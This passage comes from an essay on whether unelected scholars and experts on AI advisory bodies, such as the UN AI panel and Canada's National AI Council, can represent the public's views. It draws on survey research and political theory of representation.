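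In the same FAQ, the UN says of the panel that "inclusivity and representation are built into its design". It explains that the panel's experts come from different disciplines, regions and levels of technological development, which should help give historically underrepresented regions a voice. The UN also says that the panel does not represent any country or group of countries. These statements are compatible if the first is about the members' backgrounds and the second is about whom they speak for.

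The mix of disciplines is narrower than the claim suggests. The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each person. The following count puts each person in one category, based on the main field in their biography. Someone counts as a scholar only if they hold an academic post and work mainly in the social sciences or humanities, including law, philosophy and ethics.

| Main field | Members |
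|---|---|
| Computing, AI or engineering | 30 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Social sciences or humanities | 2 |
| Hard to classify | 5 |

Two members are clearly social science or humanities scholars: Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, an expert on children's rights in digital settings. Five others are harder to classify. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, is a journalist and also a professor at Columbia University's school of public affairs. Andrei Neznamov works on AI governance at a Russian bank and chairs a national AI ethics commission. Leslie Teo is a former chief economist who now leads development of a language model in Singapore. Martha Palmer works in both linguistics and computer science, and Aleksandra Korolova in both computer science and public affairs. If all five are included, scholars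 would hold seven of the 40 seats, still less than a fifth.

The panel does better on gender and geography. It has 19 women and 21 men, members from all five of the UN's regions, and at most two people of any nationality. But nobody designed it to match the world's population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000, each have one member. Of the eight members from African countries, three hold university posts in the United States, Switzerland or Canada. These three may well understand their home countries much better than a Norwegian colleague would, but their daily lives are probably quite unlike those of most people in those countries.

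The panel is descriptively representative in a limited sense. It roughly resembles the world's population in gender and region, but very little in education or occupation. The UN selected members first for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", which ruled out a cross-section of humanity.

The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, appointed the UN panel, giving it a form of authorisation that most advisory bodies lack. But governments appointed the members to assess evidence. The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the members have no mandate to decide which risks the world should accept. The panel's accountability is also partial. It presents its findings in public and may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the UN does not review or approve its conclusions. This sensibly protects scientists who might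 have to report something governments dislike, though it would be a strange arrangement for people meant to speak for the public.

### Canada's council and the people missing from it

The Canadian government separated the two roles less clearly. On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence with 13 members. The official announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the council both as a source of independent expert advice and as a way to bring together "public and private stakeholders". Its remit covers faster adoption of AI, support for Canadian companies, AI safety and the protection of democracy.

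American officials would have to decide which of these descriptions applied to each member. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) lists Jordan Jacobs among the members. He co-founded Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. If he is there as an independent expert, the council needs to know about his investments and how they might affect his advice. If he is there as a stakeholder, he has a seat because of his interest in the industry's success, and other people with a stake in AI can reasonably ask why they don't have one.

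The other members include an adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey, a former banker, a former national security adviser and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. The council's legislator, Thomas Pitfield, sits in the Canadian Senate, but prime ministers choose senators, so he doesn't answer to voters either. Carney will help set the agenda. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for the decisions, so Canadians can vote out a government that takes bad advice but cannot remove the people who gave it.

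The scholars on the council include Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics and works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. A government could point to both of them to say it had included the social sciences.

Later that month a campaign called AI by All published an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, to Carney, two ministers and the council's members. The letter contains two complaints that are easy to confuse because both are about who is missing from the council.

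One complaint in the letter is that the council lacks people who understand the history of social policy, the effects of digital technology on young people's mental health, AI's environmental costs, and how inequality becomes part of institutions. Appointing more academics could fill most of these gaps. A historian of the welfare state, a developmental psychologist and a sociologist of education would cover a good part of the list, and an environmental scientist would cover the rest. The complaint also shows why "a social scientist" is too vague a description of what a committee needs. Agrawal and Hadfield are distinguished social scientists by any reasonable definition, yet the letter lists whole areas of social research as missing from the council.

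The other complaint is about communities. The paper's breakdown of members by background shows people from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting, but no designated seats for civil society, Indigenous peoples, labour, disabled people or the young. Adding academics would not answer this complaint. A professor of disability studies can explain how hiring software screens out disabled applicants, and if she is disabled herself, she may also know this from experience. But no disability organisation would have sent her, and if she agreed to a compromise that disabled Canadians hated, they could not replace her.

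The difference is clearest in the letter's request for Indigenous participation "on a Nation-to-Nation basis", designed together with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. These governments can choose their own delegates, and a university department of Indigenous studies, however good, has no authority to choose for them.

The paper blurs the line between expertise and representation when it describes civil society as bringing "a form of expertise" that differs from that of government, academia or industry. It says this expertise includes closeness to communities, lived experience, advocacy and the ability to represent people who will never enter an AI laboratory. Closeness to communities and lived experience fit Brown's idea of a social perspective quite well, and a council that wanted better discussions would have good reason to seek them out. Representing people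 is different, because an organisation can be close to a community without having been chosen to speak for it, so the claim that such organisations represent the public needs a separate argument.

A year earlier, in September 2025, Canada had tried something closer to what the letter called for by setting up a temporary task force to help prepare its AI strategy. According to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, it included people from the Canadian Union of Public Employees and the First Nations Technology Council. Critics still called it "industry-dominated", and campaigners wanted a separate council for civil society and communities, but someone from a union at least has members to represent.

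Scholars have also campaigned for seats. *AI for All?*, a June 2026 petition named after the government's AI strategy, demands guaranteed representation for humanities and social science scholars on every federal AI advisory body. The petition presents this demand as "a statement of competence" based on what each discipline knows. Historians know who suffered in earlier industrial transitions, for example, and linguists can explain where a model's fluency differs from understanding. These are good reasons to appoint scholars as experts. The petition also argues that researchers documented algorithmic discrimination years before the industry admitted it, and calls them the "evidentiary record" of the communities that AI harms most. That description of the role is accurate, because someone who has shown that facial recognition fails on darker skin can present the evidence to a committee without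 claiming to speak for everyone the system misidentifies. The petition separately demands consultations in which affected communities can change the outcome.

The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences (2025), a national body that represents scholars and their associations, made a more commercial case to Canadian legislators. It argued that Canada could lose its competitive edge because people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that the humanities and social sciences can help build this trust. That may be true, and it is probably an effective argument to make to a government that wants faster adoption. But building trust for this purpose is close to the job that social scientists in British synthetic biology did not want, which was winning the public over. A Federation delegate to the council would have a real constituency, made up of scholars.

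None of these campaigns has shown that the Canadian public supports it. In mid-October the counter on AI by All's page read zero, probably because it was not working, since the letter is written in the name of organisations, academics and community leaders. The page of the scholars' petition, which dates from 12 June, showed a count of 133. An earlier open letter against the government's 2025 consultation on AI had the support of more than 160 organisations and experts, according to BCCLA's *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026). These numbers have little bearing on whether the complaints are right, since a council can lack knowledge of social policy even if only one person points it out. They matter more if campaigners want to speak for Canadians in general, because 160 organisations and experts are a small and unusually motivated part of a country of about 40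 million people.

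## Do scholars resemble the public, and do they know or share its views?

The public does not choose the scholars who sit on these bodies, but those scholars might still resemble the public, share its views, or know what its views are. Researchers can measure all three. Resemblance would count towards the descriptive test, and sharing or knowing the public's views would count towards the substantive one.

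### Where professors come from

Professors tend to have highly educated parents. In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022) listed 46,692 tenured and tenure-track professors at American universities that award doctorates. Of these, 7,204 reported their parents' education, and 22.2% of that group had at least one parent with a PhD. Only 0.9% of American adults had a PhD at around the time these professors were born. Morgan and colleagues estimate that professors are 12 to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD. The range is wide because the census counts individual adults, whereas a professor has two parents who might hold the degree.

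If social scientists were closer to ordinary life than engineers, their family backgrounds might show it. The figures from Morgan and colleagues give this idea only weak support:

| Group | A parent with a PhD | No parent educated beyond high school |
|---|---|---|
| Historians | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| Computer scientists | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Anthropologists | 23.1% | 18.0% |
| Psychologists | 20.8% | 21.1% |
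| Sociologists | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| US adults when the professors were born | 0.9% | 54.8% |

The last row describes individual adults, while the others use whichever parent had more education, so the table somewhat exaggerates the gap. Still, replacing a computer scientist with a historian would, on average, give a committee someone from a slightly more educated family. Sociologists are closer to the public. They also grew up in less wealthy areas than historians, with a median household income of about $67,000, compared with $78,000 for historians and $59,000 nationally. But sociologists resemble computer scientists in this respect much more than they resemble the population.

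Professors at the most prestigious universities have the least typical family backgrounds. Nearly 30% of those at the top-ranked institutions had a parent with a PhD, compared with 19% at the lowest-ranked ones. A government that looks for advisers at famous universities is therefore likely to find people whose childhoods were even more unusual than those of other professors.

Only about 15% of the professors on the list answered the question about their parents, and Morgan and colleagues left out lecturers on short contracts, who may come from poorer families. The eight disciplines they studied did not include philosophy or law, so the figures don't directly measure the backgrounds of the ethicists and lawyers who often sit on AI committees. Childhood is also only part of a person's experience. A sociologist whose mother cleaned offices may remember waiting for a benefit payment, but she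 now has a doctorate and a secure salary.

### Professors' politics

In Europe, professors are somewhat to the left of people in similar jobs. *Are universities left-wing bastions?* (van de Werfhorst, 2019) uses European Social Survey interviews with 234,306 people aged 25 to 65 in 31 countries between 2002 and 2016, about 1,300 of whom taught in higher education. On average, they placed themselves about 0.2 standard deviations to the left of other professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. If political views follow a bell curve, the average professor is to the left of roughly 58% of other professionals. The gaps on immigration and European integration were about the same size.

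Professors may be a poor guide to what the public thinks about immigration but a fairly good one to what it thinks about inequality. Graduates are more favourable to immigration than people without degrees, and professors are more favourable still. Graduates are also less keen than other people on having the government reduce differences in income, but professors want this a little more than other professionals do, which puts them at about the average for the whole population.

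Social science professors hardly differed from other people with social science degrees, except that they were slightly more favourable to immigration. The job seems to add little to whatever already sets these graduates apart. However, van de Werfhorst knew people's field of study in only three of the survey's eight rounds, so this comparison must rest on a small number of professors.

The imbalance looks larger in the United States. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviewed 24 studies for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities. One of the better studies, by the Higher Education Research Institute, had more than 20,000 respondents in 2016–17 and weighted their answers to match full-time teaching staff at four-year colleges. About 60% called themselves liberal or far left, 28% middle of the road and 12%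 conservative, whereas about a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal.

The scholars whom committees bring in to represent society are further from it politically than engineers are. In a 2025 survey of research universities that Shaw and Siddiqi describe, 83% of humanities faculty leaned left, compared with 68% in the social sciences and 63% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Economics is an exception. One study of voter registration found three Democrats for every Republican among economists and 42 for every Republican among anthropologists, so a committee's social scientist could come from a discipline at either end of this range.

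These numbers call for caution because only 7% of the people invited to the 2025 survey took part, and ratios of Democrats to Republicans leave out everyone who belongs to neither party. Shaw and Siddiqi point out that the most rigorous studies tend to find the smallest imbalance, even though their organisation might be expected to stress it. Headlines can make the imbalance look bigger. Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie* (2026) covers research by David Primo of the University of Rochester, who scored academics by the voting records of the politicians they donated to. Professors who donate are probably more partisan than those who don't, so the scores can't show where the average professor stands.

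It is also unclear how much party politics matters for AI. It probably matters when a committee discusses software that screens asylum applications. Van de Werfhorst found that professors in every field were more tolerant of immigration than other professionals with the same kind of degree, and in fields such as law and engineering their views also varied less. A philosopher's vote for the left is a much weaker guide to whether she would accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for better medicines.

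### What ethicists believe

Bioethicists have advised governments on moral questions for half a century, so their opinions on those questions are a more direct test. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 of them in the United States. According to *Survey*, Pierson's summary of the results, the researchers tried to contact everyone who had spoken at the field's main American conference in 2021 or 2022 or who belonged to a bioethics training programme. They reached 1,713 people, and 48% completed the survey, a much higher rate than most surveys of professors get.

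Pierson told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that the bioethicists were mostly white (81%) and liberal (87%), while 4.5% were conservative. Fewer than half belonged to an organised religion, and 61% had a parent with a degree beyond college. Pierson and colleagues found the field less diverse than both the population and other academic disciplines.

The bioethicists' moral views were close to the public's on some questions but not others. About 87% thought abortion was ethically permissible, a larger share than among the public. Only 15% would allow payment for organs such as kidneys, which the public is more willing to accept. They also tended to value saving lives equally whatever the patient's age, while the public tends to favour younger patients. But their views were fairly close to the public's on whether doctors may help patients end their own lives, which 59% of the bioethicists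 considered permissible.

Suppose a hospital regulator asks a bioethicist how software should rank patients for a scarce treatment. If she says the public thinks age should not count, she will probably be wrong. If she is asked about assisted dying instead and presents her own view as the public's, she will be roughly right. Neither she nor the regulator can tell from her training as a bioethicist whether her view on an issue matches the public's. Pierson and colleagues could tell only because other researchers had already asked the public.

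Pierson offers two explanations for the differences. Bioethicists may reach different conclusions because they spend their careers thinking about these questions, or the field may attract people who already held unusual views. Which explanation is right affects how much weight their advice deserves. If bioethicists reject payment for organs because they know more about how it harms donors, a committee has good reason to listen to them. But even then, the bioethicists would be telling the committee what they think the public ought to believe.

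*How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* replies to the worry that bioethicists are too unlike the population to have a special role in policy. It argues that they are far from uniform, since they come from several disciplines and increasingly draw on non-Western traditions. It also notes that the survey describes the whole field, whereas any one policy involves only a particular group of bioethicists. This is true, and an official could deliberately choose a more varied group. But if 4.5% of bioethicists are conservative, a panel of ten picked at random would have no conservatives about 63% of the time. An official who corrected for this would be choosing people for their politics, religion or background, and could do the same with people who are not bioethicists.

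### When does likeness matter?

Perhaps none of this matters much, since people often trust a lawyer or a doctor who is nothing like them. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge argues that likeness has costs as well as benefits. Voters may watch a representative less closely because she looks like them, for instance, and assume that she shares their interests. But Mansbridge identifies two situations in which likeness helps a representative serve people's interests: when those interests are still unformed, and when a history of mistrust makes it hard for people to talk openly to a representative from another group. (She gives two further reasons that concern a group's standing in society.)

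Mansbridge's example of an unformed interest comes from 1993, when the US Senate was about to renew a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, persuaded the Senate not to renew it. The emblem had not been an issue in her election, so her voters had given her no instructions about it, but she knew what it meant to many of them because it meant the same to her.

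AI risk is partly like this, because few people have had to decide what yearly chance of catastrophe they would accept, and a committee will often face questions that nobody has put to the public. But resembling the public helps only when the shared experience is relevant to the question. Someone who has lost a benefit payment because of a computer error will notice problems in an automated welfare system that a professor may miss. A bus driver and a philosopher are equally inexperienced with AI catastrophes, since nobody has lived through one. They do stand to gain or lose different things in the meantime, so if a new model could replace the driver but not the tenured philosopher, they might reasonably disagree about whether the same risk is worth taking.

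Public trust in AI's developers and regulators is also low. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many felt the same about companies' ability to develop it responsibly. Mansbridge was writing about a somewhat different kind of mistrust, between social groups such as Black citizens and white politicians. A warehouse worker who distrusts AI companies might be happy to talk to a sociologist. But where people suspect that the educated look down on them, having a professor speak for them is unlikely to help.

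Where Mansbridge's conditions hold, they count against relying on scholars, whose backgrounds are so unlike the public's. But if lack of resemblance disqualified scholars from representing the public, it would disqualify most legislators as well. The political scientist Nicholas Carnes found in *White-Collar Government* (2013) that the average member of the US Congress had spent less than 2% of their working life before office in manual or service jobs, although more than half of Americans hold such jobs.

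*The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, an article on health policy, argues that elections either select politicians who promote the public's values or give politicians a reason to promote them, while unelected bioethicists will often apply their own values. The electoral incentive is far from perfect, and it may be very weak for a politician with a safe seat. But unelected scholars don't have it at all, so the case for treating them as representatives depends more heavily on whether they share the public's views or know what the public wants.

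### Do AI experts agree with the public?

Several studies have compared AI experts' views with the public's. Most of these experts are not social scientists or humanities scholars, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether philosophers or sociologists would agree with the public about AI.

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, a few of which dealt with ethics or social science. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts). In both groups, more than half were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

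In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked more specifically about risk. In October 2023 they emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 118 completed the survey. They asked 396 registered US voters the same questions. Both groups rated how likely 18 scenarios were within a decade or two and how much damage they would do. The scenarios included biased hiring, terrorist attacks with AI weapons and human extinction.

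Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the difference was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. Voters were especially worried about terrorists and other people misusing AI. They also preferred slower development, while the experts were more willing to keep the current pace or speed it up. But both groups saw a similar overall pattern, in which disasters such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic disruption or loss of privacy but would do more harm. More than half of each group wanted international bodies, treaties and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risk, rather than companies or national governments.

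If these results are right, a machine-learning researcher on the regulator's committee could identify quite accurately which risks worry people most. But she would probably underestimate how worried they are and how much progress they would give up to be safer. The regulator most needs to know these two things when it decides whether to allow the release.

The study is too small to be strong evidence by itself. Fewer than 2% of the invited experts took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong feelings about AI. The experts also came from around the world, while the voters were all American, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. The voter sample was so unbalanced that, after weighting, it was only as precise as a sample of about 140 people. But Pew's much larger samples show a gap in the same direction, which makes this study's finding more believable.

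*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) contains the most encouraging result for scholars. Among influential people in AI, academics were the second closest group to the public, after people under 38, and older influencers were the furthest away. Moreira and colleagues collected the fears and hopes expressed in *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people it had named the most influential in AI in 2023. They then showed 330 Americans pairs of these statements and asked which one they would rather have spent money on, looking back from ten years in the future. They used the votes to rank 40 statements and measured how close each group of influencers was to the public from that ranking.

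This suggests that academics are better judges of what matters to people than billionaires are, though it doesn't show that they are good judges. Academics made up only 19% of the list, and Moreira and colleagues did not separate computer scientists from philosophers or sociologists. The influencers did not answer the same questions as the public, and their views come from what journalists chose to ask and print. The article is also inconsistent about whether the men or the women in its public sample were more hopeful about AI, which is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences it reports.

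The views of women and people of colour on the *Time* list did not closely match those of women and people of colour in the public sample. Moreira and colleagues suggest that people from these groups who succeed in AI may have adapted to the industry's culture. It is equally possible that people famous enough to be on the list think about AI differently from people who aren't. Either way, a committee of professors that matched the population in sex and race could still differ greatly from it in views and priorities.

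Three issues that social scientists have done much to draw attention to ranked low among the 40 statements. Removing bias from hiring software came 30th, avoiding the exploitation of workers in the Global South who produce training data came 32nd, and inclusive and democratic development of AI, which the Canadian campaigners want much more of, came 33rd. "Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights" came first, and preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. A low rank does not mean that people oppose a goal, since each statement was ranked against 39 others. But a sociologist who told the regulator that hiring bias was the public's main concern would have been wrong about this group of Americans.

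None of these comparisons covers the views of AI ethicists, or of social scientists and humanities scholars as a group. Sociologists may be much closer to the public on AI than machine-learning researchers are. The bioethics survey suggests that they would agree with the public on some questions and disagree on others, but this is only a guess because organ payments are quite unlike AI. To find out, someone would have to ask scholars from each discipline and the public the same questions about AI.

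### Guessing what other people think

A scholar who disagrees with the public could still describe its views accurately, just as a Conservative pollster can predict how many people will vote Labour. But people who advise on policy don't seem to be very good at judging public opinion, even though they get plenty of practice.

In *The people think what I think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira compared public opinion with estimates of it by Americans who work in politics without being elected, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. The estimates were often wrong, and people who supported a policy tended to think it was more popular than its opponents did. This bias, which psychologists call a false consensus effect, appeared among both Democrats and Republicans and across occupations. Earlier research had found that elected politicians also misjudge public opinion, as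 they tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they really are.

Furnas and LaPira did not study professors or ask about the release of AI models, and a sociologist who regularly reads opinion surveys may well estimate public opinion better than a lobbyist. But the error they describe comes from treating one's own view as typical. Anyone can easily make that mistake, and it should be even easier to make on a new subject with few published polls to correct it.

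The error is also worse in a group whose members agree with one another. Suppose 40% of the public would accept the release of the new model, and committee members who favour the release guess 50% while those who oppose it guess 30%. An evenly divided committee would average its guesses to 40%. A committee whose members all favour the release would settle on 50%, and each member would feel more confident because everyone else had said the same. A committee of scholars who share a political outlook as well as a profession may have this problem on any question where that outlook matters.

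Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested social scientists more directly in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). They asked teams of researchers to predict, month by month for a year, changes in American society, including in political polarisation, support for the parties, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. Every team received past data on the subject it was forecasting. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120, and teams could take new data into account.

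On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that next month will be like this month or that a trend will continue in a straight line. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate when they had studied the subject they were forecasting, combined several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

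Predicting how society will change is harder than describing what people think today, and the forecasts covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when almost anyone would have struggled. The results therefore don't show that social scientists are bad at judging current opinion on AI, but they weaken the idea that general training in social science gives someone special insight into society. A political scientist who has spent years studying attitudes to AI might be a good guide to them, but the regulator would have to look for that particular expertise, because a seat reserved for the social sciences could also go to someone who studies an unrelated subject, such as medieval trade.

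### Couldn't a scholar just run a survey?

A sociologist could reasonably reply that she doesn't need to guess the public's views because she can ask people. John Evans recommended this approach to bioethicists who claim to apply the public's values. Survey researchers can help a committee by asking clear questions and by noticing when others have asked bad ones.

But once she has done the survey, others can use its findings without her being there to represent society. If she tells the regulator that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the regulator should believe her because 5,410 people answered Pew's questions, and an engineer at the same meeting could report the same number.

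A survey also measures opinion only on the questions it contains. Gruetzemacher and colleagues let people choose between speeding up AI development, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. None of these options mentions a 1 in 10,000 risk or what people would get in return for accepting it. Someone who wants to slow AI down might still allow a model that helped to cure a disease, and someone who wants to speed it up might reject this risk. The sociologist would have to infer the public's answer from its answers to other questions, and her own opinions can easily influence that inference.

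Small changes in wording can matter too. In the ranking by Moreira and colleagues, avoiding AI "that can be used to cause violence" came fifth, while avoiding the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th. It seems unlikely that people are so unconcerned about engineered diseases. Some voters may not have known the word "pathogen", or the statement may have faced stronger competitors, since each participant saw only ten pairs. Bioethicists' survey answers can also be hard to interpret. Many said that preventing a death was equally important at any age, but Pierson suspected that some had simply found it hard to choose between a baby, a ten-year-old and a 25-year-old.

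Even a well-worded survey mostly records what people think before they have heard the evidence or talked it over, and their answers may change once they have. Committees also change the question. Halfway through a meeting, the company might offer to release the model only to hospitals, or to wait six months while outsiders test it. The sociologist's survey did not ask about either offer. She can propose a new survey, which will take weeks, or say what she thinks people would want.

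## Can scholars speak for people who never chose them?

A sociologist who tells the regulator what she thinks people would want hasn't been elected or authorized to speak for them, but she might still represent them. Many people speak for others without being chosen. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, had a real claim to speak for Black Americans, although they never elected him as their spokesman.

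The best case for giving scholars this role rests on five premises:

1. People can represent others who did not elect them and do not resemble them.
2. Representatives who appoint themselves can be legitimate.
3. A good decision depends on hearing every important argument, however few people hold it.
4. Scholars can judge what people would want if they knew more, and can speak for those who cannot attend, such as children and future generations.
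5. Some decisions are too urgent or too secret to involve the public.

Each premise is at least partly true, so the case needs a better answer than a reminder that nobody voted for the sociologist.

### Becoming a representative by accident

In *Speaking for Others*, the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a public matter, although no election or other systematic procedure selected them. She gives the example of a resident who goes to a council meeting to speak only for himself and becomes such a representative when the councillors treat his complaints as the whole neighbourhood's.

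A sociologist can become society's representative in the same way. Suppose the regulator's committee invites her because no member of the public will be at the meeting. The chair asks her what society thinks, the members rely on her answer, and the minutes record that "society would not accept the release". Salkin lists four ways an audience can make someone a representative: inviting her to stand in for a group, treating her as a credible source on what it wants, relying on what she says about it, and attributing her words to the group. The committee has done all four, perhaps without anyone there thinking about representation.

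The first premise is therefore true, but it only describes how people become representatives. An informal representative can still do harm by getting a group's views wrong or drawing attention away from the group. Salkin writes that one cannot "impeach the unelected," so the group may have no way to stop her.

Salkin also argues that an audience, such as a committee, should not treat someone as a group's spokesperson unless it has concluded that she probably knows enough, that she is willing, that the group has authorised her or would, and that any standing objection to her taking the role has been answered. The sociologist might be willing, and she might know enough if she studies attitudes to AI. But the committee has no basis for concluding that the public would authorise her, since hardly anyone outside her field has heard of her. By this test, the chair should have asked a narrower question,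 such as what surveys have found about AI and jobs.

Salkin calls people conscripts if they do not know they have the role or do not want it. A conscript who can strongly influence what a committee believes may have a duty to perform the role properly or disavow it, unless the role is demeaning or too burdensome. The sociologist could easily disavow it by telling the chair that she can report what her interviewees said but does not know what people across the country would say about this release.

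A disavowal doesn't always work, though. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, discuss Elizabeth Ganter's interviews with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander civil servants in Australia. One of them, Jay, kept telling his colleagues to go out and ask Aboriginal people themselves. They still heard whatever he said as the Indigenous perspective, and he eventually resorted to putting on a blank face. A sociologist at an AI meeting is in a much more comfortable position than Jay, but she doesn't control how her remarks are recorded either.

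Salkin argues that only someone with a group's authorisation can make concessions on its behalf, so even a willing informal representative cannot make them. Townsend and Lupin similarly distinguish speaking *as* a member of a group, which expresses its perspective, from speaking *for* it, which can commit the group. When a drug company's spokesperson announces a trial result, for example, the company has to stand by the claim. If the AI company offers to release its model only to hospitals, the sociologist can say that this seems better than a general release, but she cannot accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

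### Who authorises a volunteer?

In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", implying that a charity nobody had elected could not represent the world's poor. The political theorist Laura Montanaro takes the question seriously in *Who Elected Oxfam?*. Oxfam took part in the World Bank's discussions of debt relief as a representative of the poor, and elections could not have given it that role because there is no world electorate. Elections also do little for people affected by another country's decisions. The farmer abroad who faces the same added risk from the new AI model as its customers has no vote in the regulator's country, so a scholar who raises his situation gives him a voice that the country's elections do not.

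Montanaro distinguishes the *claimed constituency*, the people someone says they represent, from the *authorising constituency*, the people who can approve that person and demand an account. In an election, the two are usually the same group. The singer Bono claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he seeks authorisation from the more than 7 million members of ONE, an organisation he co-founded. If few of those members are the Africans he claims to speak for, he may still benefit those Africans, for instance by helping to persuade rich countries to spend more on fighting disease. But Montanaro would not call this recognisably democratic, and thinks its effects should be judged with particular care.

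So the second premise is true under certain conditions. A self-appointed representative has democratic credentials to the extent that the people she claims to represent can authorise her and hold her to account without an election. We should also ask how her work affects them and everyone else.

By this standard, a philosopher who speaks for society has a weaker claim to represent people than Bono does, because ONE's members can at least leave if they dislike what he does. She claims to speak for everyone, but only her university, her funders, the colleagues who review her work and the official who chose her for the committee can reward or sanction her. They can punish her for a bad argument, but probably not for misdescribing what bus drivers want.

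Montanaro also warns that self-appointed representatives can make democracy less equal if they speak for people whom existing institutions already serve well. Scholars pose this risk because they tend to come from unusually educated families. Even a professor who sincerely tries to speak for everyone may add weight to the concerns of graduates, which plenty of people already voice.

An unelected representative may need more authorisation in some settings than in others. Political Science Now's *Systemic Representation* describes a framework that applies different democratic standards to different parts of the political system. A philosopher who writes a newspaper article about the risks of AI competes with other writers, and anyone who disagrees can say so. If she is the only person at a closed meeting who isn't an engineer or an official, the others might not be able to contradict her account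 of the public, so she needs better credentials for giving it.

### Every argument, in the wrong proportions

Perhaps the committee should look for someone to represent a discourse rather than people. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, argue that democracy can represent discourses as well as people. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of an issue, including who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In their view, Bono's claim makes most sense as a claim to represent one discourse about Africa, in which Africans are victims of an unjust world and have a claim on the conscience of the rich. This discourse may be only weakly present in Africa itself.

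Dryzek and Niemeyer see no need to represent discourses in proportion to their support, because an objection to a policy can be sound even if hardly anyone makes it. Proportional representation can even do harm. When most members of a group lean one way at the start, discussion tends to push them further that way, so the group needs enough people who will push back. They compare these people to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint and could be useful even if nobody shared his position.

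Suppose the regulator wants a panel of ten to discuss the new model, and that public opinion divides as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Position on the release | Share of the public | Seats on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it until the risk of catastrophe is lower | 45% | 2 |
| Refuse it until companies fix existing harms, such as biased hiring | 25% | 2 |
| Allow it for the sake of medicine | 15% | 2 |
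| Allow it to keep up with rival countries | 10% | 2 |
| Allow it because governments should not restrict software | 5% | 2 |

This is a good panel for finding arguments. If the regulator had picked ten people at random instead, it would have had about a 60% chance of missing the last position (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Missing it would be a loss even if the position is wrong, because its supporters are the most likely to ask whether the regulator has the legal power to stop the release.

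The panel is terribly suited to voting. If its members voted in line with their positions, it would allow the release by six votes to four, although 70% of the public would refuse it. The result also depends on how finely the organisers divide the positions. If they treated the three reasons for allowing the release as a single pro-technology discourse, there would be three discourses and six seats, and the panel would refuse the release by four votes to two, even though public opinion hadn't changed.

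Dryzek and Niemeyer know that whoever maps the discourses has power. In one of their methods, researchers ask perhaps several hundred people to rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue, then use statistics to find common patterns in the rankings. The people whose rankings best match a pattern can represent that discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that this seems to replace politics with social science and risks "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite". As safeguards, they suggest drawing the statements from ordinary political language, asking participants whether the results describe them accurately, and letting the people who fit a discourse choose their own representative.

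These representatives do not face re-election, so their accountability consists of giving reasons. They may change their minds, but they have to justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse they came to represent. For example, if someone who joined the AI panel to argue about existing harms starts talking about economic competitiveness instead, she has to explain why the people who worry about biased hiring should accept her new position.

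Philosophers might be very good at this, because much of their training consists of stating positions they do not hold and working out what follows from them. But the method gives scholars no priority. Dryzek and Niemeyer illustrate the method with a study of Russia in the late 1990s, which found three political discourses. The people who fitted them best were a public relations manager, a nationalist teacher, a student and a construction worker who reported no interest in politics.

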